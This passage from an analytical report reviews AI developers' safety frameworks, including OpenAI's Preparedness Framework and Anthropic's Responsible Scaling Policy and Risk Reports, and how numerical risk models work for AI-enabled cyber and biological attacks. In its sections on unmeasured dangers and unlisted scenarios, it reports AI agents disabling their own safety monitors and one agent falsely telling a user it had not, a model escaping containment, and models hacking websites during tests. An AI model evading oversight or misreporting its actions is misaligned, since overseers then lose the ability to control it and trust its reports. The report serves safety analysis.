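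Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how the rule is read. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because it had not yet specified a Critical standard. On a looser reading, the halt applies only once OpenAI has determined that a model is Critical, and by 1 September it had written new requirements. The text gives the looser reading some support, since it calls for additional safeguards, not specifically a halt, when a model is only forecast to reach the threshold. Because the rule allows both readings, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has broken it, which makes it a poor commitment.

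On 18 August OpenAI was still promising the expected update to its framework, and its September announcements used the 2025 definition of Critical. The company therefore worked out what safeguards such a model needed when it already had the model and was considering a release, which is when the temptation to set an easy standard is greatest. It also had little time, because the Critical warning came only six months after OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026.

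OpenAI published no probability that Astra would cause a catastrophe, and it hardly needed one to justify its cheaper precautions. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. Suppose that the computing for one training run costs $100 million, so that monitoring costs $20 million, and that monitoring would avert half of a $200 billion catastrophe. These figures are invented, apart from the 20%. The break-even probability of a catastrophe is then 0.02%, so being unable to rule out the danger is almost reason enough to pay for monitoring. If a long halt to all development cost $20 billion and averted the same loss, the break-even probability would be 20%. OpenAI would then need a real estimate of the risk, because being unable to rule it out would not be enough to justify the halt.

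### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

Cyberattacks were on OpenAI's list before Astra existed, and the company had tests ready. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only dangers like this, which someone has already named and found a way to measure. He considers it a doomed strategy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially against an AI system more capable than the people writing the list. The framework's 2023 version treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI revises the framework once a new danger becomes known.

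Mowshowitz also thinks the tests can exclude risks they are meant to catch. An AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might cause harm slowly, so persuasion would not count as instantaneous. People could in principle reverse the harm, but they might not want to, because the system would have persuaded them not to.

Requiring risks to be measurable still makes sense, because if OpenAI promised to stop at a level of ability that nobody could detect, the promise would have no practical effect. OpenAI can also reply that its Research Categories exist for dangers it cannot yet measure well. The five categories are acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Mowshowitz answers that being hard to quantify does not make a danger smaller. He wants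 OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for these abilities anyway, and to rely on cautious judgement until better tests exist.

Events in October 2026 bear on this dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In each, an AI agent doing routine software work considered whether to preserve a safety monitor, then treated its ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the monitor. One agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

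OpenAI's framework had listed "Undermining Safeguards" as a Research Category since April 2025, and the category's description included sabotage of safeguards by a model. So the objection is wrong if it means that the framework left this danger out. But ABC News reports that 18 months after naming the category, OpenAI was still developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade this kind of monitoring.

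In one test before Astra's release, OpenAI checked whether an agent would try to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused its request. Astra never did. The October agents instead had to interpret an unclear instruction, and nobody had refused them anything. A model could do perfectly on the test and still fail in that situation.

The framework's planned response has a related gap. If a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked ability, OpenAI must show that its safeguards hold up against any tendency to undermine them that the company has discovered in the model. The requirement does not cover undiscovered tendencies.

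Promoting the category would not necessarily have prevented the October cases, because a Tracked Category needs a reliable evaluation, which OpenAI lacked. But some precautions don't need one. Agents without permission to change the monitor can't disable it, whether they would try once in ten tasks or once in ten million. After the incidents, OpenAI said it was working to make monitoring harder to disable. It could have started that work when it named the danger. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for setting a threshold, but not for deciding whether to take any precautions.

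The break-in at Hugging Face points to a different fault. OpenAI had identified the right scenario and had a suitable precaution, but left it off because it underestimated the model. The 2025 framework had warned that a model with strong hacking skills might bypass the barriers around it, including "sandboxing or monitoring services", and OpenAI was tracking those skills. Yet *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the incident.

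Pachocki said in August that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected." Research Categories cannot help with a danger that nobody has thought of, and Mowshowitz is right that revising the list after a danger appears may be too late. General precautions can help more, because isolating training from the internet, limiting what agents may change and monitoring everything they do would obstruct many kinds of misbehaviour, including some that no threat model describes. OpenAI expanded all three precautions in August.

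OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. Ideally the documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. Under the five tests, the company has to act on a danger only after someone identifies it, whereas a safety case would require the developer to justify going ahead. The quality of that argument would still depend on how well the developer had identified what could go wrong.

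## Anthropic's capability thresholds and risk reports

OpenAI worked out what safeguards Astra needed when it already had the model and was preparing to release it. A developer can decide this earlier by making an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have a stated safeguard in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its first safety policy around such commitments in September 2023. It has since revised the policy eight times, and in February 2026 it dropped the most demanding commitment, which was to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

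### What an if-then commitment leaves open

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model must make sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it, and must delay the model until that safeguard is ready.

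The promise covers only what to do if the capability appears, so someone who expects it next year and someone who doubts it will ever come can both support it. The doubter can agree because they expect the promise to require very little of anyone. The adaptive water plans in California had the same advantage. Managers could agree to add efficiency measures if reserves fell, even if they disagreed about how dry the future would be.

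The developer still has to judge several likelihoods. It must decide which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how sure it must be that a model lacks them, and which attackers the safeguards have to stop. It must also forecast roughly when safeguards will be needed, because they take time to build. According to Anthropic's (2026) policy log, the company published plans for its stronger weapons safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first used them.

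Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. At the time, all of Anthropic's models had baseline safeguards called ASL-2 ("AI Safety Level 2"). A model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the files that store what it has learned, from thieves who did not work for a government.

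Anthropic used likelihood to decide which thieves to guard against. The May update excluded sophisticated insiders, for reasons given in the changelog of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons scenarios required large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. The likelihood of an attack therefore affected the strength of the safeguards but not the capability threshold.

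### The May 2025 decision

Eight days after that update, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but said that because of the model's knowledge of such weapons, staff could not clearly rule this out the way they had for every earlier model. Under version 2.2, if staff could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, they would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

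"Cannot rule out" requires much less evidence of danger than "probably has". Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model could give a dangerous level of help. The model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but they can't rule it out. A company that acted only when a model had probably crossed the threshold would leave its safeguards unchanged, while Anthropic would strengthen them.

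The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a false alarm, the company pays for safeguards the model does not need, and the model refuses biologists' harmless questions. In a miss, the company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost $20 million per model and prevent an average loss of $1 billion for each dangerous model. The table applies these invented figures to 100 models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous.

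| Rule for strengthening safeguards | False alarms | Misses | Cost of safeguards | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If staff cannot rule out danger | 90 | 0 | $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| If the model is probably dangerous | 0 | 10 | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The break-even probability here is 2%, so strengthening the safeguards is clearly worthwhile at 10%. Waiting until the probability reached 50% would make sense only if the safeguards cost $500 million per model.

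"Cannot rule out" is therefore a probability rule without a number. The test in version 2.2 was whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances in ways to improve finished models. Testers can never bring the chance down to zero, so someone has to decide whether 5%, 1% or 0.1% is low enough. With a break-even probability of 2%, a tester who treats 5% as ruled out will make serious mistakes.

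Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that level of ability was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible, since the effort of writing a report is small compared with the harm from missing such a danger. It also meant that much less depended on whether the model had crossed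 the threshold, which the company could no longer determine from its tests.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the whole system. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now argued that no company could keep overall risk low alone. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened, but wrote that "it looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". It gave up the promise because of a forecast about its competitors, without giving that forecast a probability.

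The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. It may pause at other times, but it doesn't have to.

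Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

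They became more positive after studying the new policy. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new public reports, especially their coverage of models Anthropic uses only internally. Their main remaining concern was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

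Williams and Freund also write that the old incentives gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious weakness in any if-then commitment when whoever makes it also judges whether the condition has been met. The temptation to find that a model is still below the threshold grows with the cost of the safeguard.

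An outside judge could have dealt with that problem without removing the promise. The rewrite instead changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises to make important decisions.

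### The thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What a model or group of models must be able to do | What Anthropic promises to do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better |
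| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon about as harmful as Covid-19 or worse | Extend safeguards of that strength to the most likely routes, and advise governments on the most worrying ones |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk |
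| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Pursue security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards |

A plausible danger is enough to meet the sabotage threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is "merely plausible", this argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the models are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably also need monitoring, limits on what the models can reach, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive. The policy sensibly covers the danger once it is plausible and recommends more protection as it becomes more likely, but it gives no probability at which the simple argument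 stops being enough.

The word "plausible" also appears in the research threshold, which is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If researchers would normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year, they would have to make it about 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in that year.

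In July Anthropic clarified that this threshold applies only if the trend in progress seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall rate unchanged, the threshold would not apply, because the trend might simply continue. A rule about what to do if a capability appears therefore now includes a forecast of what will happen next. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, and it changed the wording in April and again in July.

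The threshold for new weapons changed too. In February it covered any model that could significantly help a team trying to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Since May it has covered models that could replace scarce experts in making weapons about as harmful as Covid-19 or worse. The new version therefore includes less severe disasters but fewer kinds of help. A model that helped a team in another way, such as by making production much cheaper, might not cross it.

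### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The report must explain how Anthropic chose its threat models and include at least those behind the four thresholds. For each threat model, it sets out the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

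Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models would create much of the same danger anyway. If its safeguards later differ from those in the report, it must track and disclose the change. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high but continues partly because its own models add little to it, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

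Under Anthropic's rules, likelihood becomes relevant after the threat models have been chosen. A danger can pass OpenAI's five selection tests without any estimate of how likely it is, but assessing overall risk requires such an estimate. Anthropic's policy does not, however, require a numerical probability.

### One threat model from scenario to safeguard

The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz quotes and summarises its threat model for new biological weapons in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In that model, a well-funded group sets out to design a weapon more dangerous than any before it, succeeds in making it, and releases it deliberately or by accident. An AI model could make this more likely by replacing the few specialists who could otherwise design such a weapon. Anthropic calls each step "plausible but unlikely" and the whole sequence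 "highly unlikely".

The report gives rough likelihoods for the steps, which Mowshowitz paraphrases.

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A particular group makes an attempt | 1–10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 | 1–10% |
| Somebody releases the weapon within a decade, once it exists | 5–20% |

Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends. That would make sense if there were about ten such groups.

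The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also looks at how much its models help with realistic biological work and how they compare with experts. It argues that the models have poor strategic judgement and that a single conversation is therefore unlikely to help a weapons team much. On this basis, it rates the risk as low but not negligible.

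The scenario is useful here because it identifies the step where AI matters most, which is where the classifiers can help. The probabilities are less useful because they do not show how much of the risk comes from Anthropic's models or how much of that risk the classifiers remove. Mowshowitz raises part of this problem when he asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help the AI gives.

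A rough calculation shows why these missing figures matter. Anthropic's report notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, taken here as $200 billion a year. Anthropic also expects that a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. At the high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, the expected damage is then $400 billion a year. If unprotected Claude models would account for 1% of this and classifiers prevent half of their share, the classifiers would save $2 billion a year. At the low estimate, they would save only $5 million. If they cost $50 million a year, they would be worth the money only at the high estimate.

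Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low. He points out that the chain has only three steps, that Anthropic considers the first one likely to be happening already, and that dangerous pathogens have escaped by accident before. He also expects more groups to try if they believe they can succeed, which means the steps are not independent. If AI tripled the chance of success and this tripled the chance of an attempt, the risk would rise ninefold.

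The classifiers also had a gap that none of these estimates covered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on traffic from about 50,000 people whom outside firms had recruited to give feedback on the models. This traffic was labeled as internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main worry is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere. The company was right to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, but they were only partly in place for eleven months.

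Anthropic has since become better at attacking its own classifiers. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attack in all 24 comparisons with its public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the programmes. It should improve the estimate of how often the classifiers fail, but it will not find traffic that never passes through them.

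### What "low" means

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Cyberattacks are not one of the four thresholds, although OpenAI considered them serious enough to require its strictest safeguards for Astra. Anthropic argued its evidence probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

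Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", but he notes that nobody has strictly defined these labels, so it is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about the words. If "low" meant between 0.1% and 1% a year, for example, critics could say which evidence pointed to a higher figure, and Anthropic could compare the rating with its break-even probability for an expensive safeguard.

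The lack of definitions makes outside review harder but not impossible. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A reviewer can reject an argument without having a better estimate of the risk, and here Anthropic had to publish the argument first.

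### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A Risk Report can only analyse the threat models that its authors have thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, consider this a basic fault in all safety policies of this kind. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews policies from five developers, including Anthropic's from March 2025. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. Developers try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some work on better detectors, but they have almost no plan for the mines they can't detect.

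Collman and colleagues argue that the dangers people can describe in advance are neither a complete list nor a representative sample. Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that it had not left out any threat model with substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues object to this, much as Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's test of measurability. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has identified, and to state how much risk they would accept. They think even a guess would be enough, because others could then criticise it.

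The August report makes a similar claim about sabotage by misaligned AI. It lists eight ways this could happen, such as planting faults in code or spoiling the training data of later models, and argues that these are sufficient for assessing the risk. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks dealing with the eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the company had not prepared for those eight in particular, since such preparation may not protect against the others.

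Anthropic's best answer is that a probability for unknown dangers would be almost entirely made up. Experts' guesses could easily fall on both sides of the break-even probability for stopping development, and a low official figure might falsely reassure people. The Risk Reports also meet part of the demand, since Anthropic must now judge overall risk and weigh it against the benefits, which Version 2.2 did not require.

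That answer justifies leaving out a precise figure, but not claiming that the list is sufficient. Anthropic also has some evidence about how often it misses problems. Mowshowitz describes evaluations in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. None of the eight listed paths describes a model attacking an unrelated website during a test.

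Another example concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. Training is not supposed to reward or punish this reasoning, because that might teach a model to hide its intentions. By mistake, the reasoning affected rewards in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of this error, but then found more.

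Anthropic could record each such surprise, how long it went unnoticed, and whether an existing threat model covered it. These records would help readers judge the many arguments in a Risk Report that depend on Anthropic noticing a problem in time. They would not give the probability of a catastrophe, since small mistakes may be a poor guide to large ones.

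## Numerical models of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks

Anthropic's rough figures for a new biological weapon implied a probability between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Some readers will conclude such numbers are useless, but researchers at SaferAI, who produced the phishing estimates for an attack on an S&P 500 company, think developers should make more of these estimates and make them more carefully.

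In their December 2025 paper, Touzet and colleagues argue that developers mostly measure capabilities, which are only an input to a risk estimate. A model's score on a set of hacking puzzles doesn't show who will use the model, whom they will attack or how well the victims will defend themselves. So a company can't judge from a score alone, or from a scenario without estimates, whether the benefits of release outweigh the danger.

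### What nuclear power and aviation do

Touzet and colleagues look to industries that have managed catastrophic risks for decades. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply probabilities systematically to accidents at nuclear power plants. It used event trees, which start from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. It combined them with fault trees, which start from a failed safety system and trace the combinations of faults that could have caused it. Four years later, equipment failures and human errors combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. The older method, which tested a plant against a short list of severe accidents, was poor at predicting such sequences, and the industry adopted the probabilistic method.

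Regulators also kept the short list. Nuclear plant operators must still show that a plant would survive a major break in a coolant pipe under pessimistic assumptions, however unlikely the break is. Aircraft makers must show that a plane can climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme does not accept probabilistic evidence when certifying that submarines will stay watertight, because nobody can verify such evidence.

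Practice in these industries therefore supports estimating probabilities, but not choosing every scenario by its probability. They require protection against a list of severe accidents regardless of how likely each one is, and use probabilities to find dangers missing from that list and to decide where else to spend money.

Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar mix for AI, and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. No test can show that a probability is zero, because passing one shows only that a system survives the conditions tested. They acknowledge that AI developers are far from this standard. Developers train a model without designing its inner workings part by part, so they cannot list all the ways it might fail.

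### How to build a model

As in the S&P 500 example, modellers split an attack into steps, estimate each one from past incidents, experiments or expert judgement, and multiply the estimates. They do this once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. The difference between the two results is the risk that AI adds.

The estimates are uncertain, so modellers give each step a range of values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible results.

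Suppose an attack has two steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Multiplying the average chances, 30% for each step, gives 9%. If the steps are independent, the true figure has a one-in-four chance of being 1%, a one-in-two chance of being 5% and a one-in-four chance of being 25%. The average is still 9%, but a planner who sees the full range knows that the risk might be nearly three times as high.

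The steps may not be independent, because one AI model could help with both. If they are always both hard or both easy, the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 25%, and the average rises to 13%. A modeller who ignored this connection would underestimate the average risk by almost a third and give the worst case half the probability it should have.

### A phishing model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to represent such connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those it influences. For each node, the modeller enters the probability of every possible state, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, software updates the others.

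Their case study is phishing. The nodes include how well an AI model writes, how credible the email is, who the attacker is, how often defences detect the email and how fast defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Jackson and colleagues collect evidence for these nodes from experiments, company reports and crime statistics. Heiding and colleagues found in an experiment that 54% of people clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, about the same as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, though this alone doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused.

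The published network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues do not calculate a probability from it. A much smaller version with some invented numbers shows what a finished network could do. In this version, half of companies use an AI filter that stops 97.25% of AI-written phishing emails, and the other half use an older filter that stops 80%. Employees click on 54% of the emails that get through.

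| Situation | Chance that an AI-written email gets a click |
|---|---|
| Company with the AI filter | 1.5% |
| Company with the older filter | 10.8% |
| Average company | 6.1% |
| Average company, if every company adopts the AI filter | 1.5% |
| Average company, if AI-written emails become no more convincing than ordinary phishing | 1.4% |

The last two rows compare a measure companies can take with one AI developers might take. Both would cut the risk by about three-quarters, so a planner could choose the cheaper one. A planner can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome. If an employee has clicked on such an email, there is an 88% chance that the company had the older filter. Jackson and colleagues want networks to help answer questions of this kind, such as which defence would reduce the risk most, and a planner who puts usefulness first asks the same questions.

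The modelers acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, and that security companies, whose reports supply much of the evidence, may exaggerate threats to sell their products. They also acknowledge that simple networks treat each step as a success or a failure and leave out partial successes. Modelers have to keep revising the structure as attackers change their methods, and no good dataset exists for checking the results.

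Most importantly, Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning a test result into a probability. The small example uses a detection rate from an experiment as if it also applied in real companies, where attackers can keep rewriting an email until it gets through.

### Forecasting human-caused epidemics

Modellers of biological attacks rely more on expert judgement than modellers of phishing, because phishing happens every day and biological attacks are rare. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

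The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, also reports how much experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

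The experts therefore thought that these measures would together reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Assuming such an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the measures would save an average of $8.5 billion a year and be worth adopting if they cost less than that. Planners could not have calculated this break-even cost from the 1.25% estimate alone.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match them.

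### Why conditional forecasts are useful to both sides

The 1.5% estimate is a conditional forecast, which states how likely one event is if another happens. People who favour the probability-first view can compare the number with other risks, while those who favour the usefulness-first view get an observable warning sign and an estimate of what safeguards would achieve. Neither group has to know when the warning sign will appear. A government that had decided in advance to require DNA screening once a model matched the virologists would have acted in 2025, even if its advisers had expected the match to take at least five more years.

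Conditional forecasts are like if-then commitments with probabilities attached, but they do not necessarily measure cause and effect. An expert might reason that if a model can pass the virology test, AI must be advancing quickly in other ways that also make an epidemic more likely. Blocking the model's help with virology would then reduce the risk by less than the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

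Another reason for caution is that people may overestimate how much an event will change their beliefs. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median answer was 0.3%, although the earlier experts' answers had implied that it would be about 1.5% by then. The comparison is rough, because different people answered and some developers had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime.

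### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

The main purpose of that survey was to predict the results of an experiment. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in cells. Active Site randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

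Parry and colleagues compared the results with the predictions of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

| | Completed all three tasks with the internet alone | Completed all three tasks with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
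| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found only a small difference, which may well be due to chance.

Forecasters made opposite mistakes in the two studies. AI passed a written virology test years earlier than they expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected. A modeller who estimated the risk of an epidemic directly from the test score would have missed this difference between the test and the laboratory. Breaking the attack into steps allowed researchers to measure one of them. The trial used AI models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's far stronger models would help.

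When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them kept the same answer, which is reasonable if they thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be between $50 million and $10 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth buying at either end of the range if it cost $20 million a year, but only at the higher end if it cost $1 billion. The range narrowed considerably once forecasters had seen the results and one another's estimates, though agreement within a panel doesn't show that its estimates are right.

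### The survey of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider set of harms. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, from loss of privacy to weapons, in a three-round Delphi survey. In this method, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

For each risk, the experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world. Assuming that governments and organisations took no further AI-specific measures, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or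 weapons design.

The 95% confidence interval for that last figure is 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed, but its width suggests they disagreed a lot. If 100 experts rated this risk, for example, the standard deviation of their answers would be about 24 percentage points, which is more than the average.

Averages can also be much higher than the typical answer. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9% but the median is 1%. The biological studies reported medians, which may be one reason their figures are so much lower.

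Combining the 24 estimates into a total would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but overlapping risks are not independent. The definition of catastrophe is uneven as well. It treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, which is far below the value that governments usually place on saving a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally severe.

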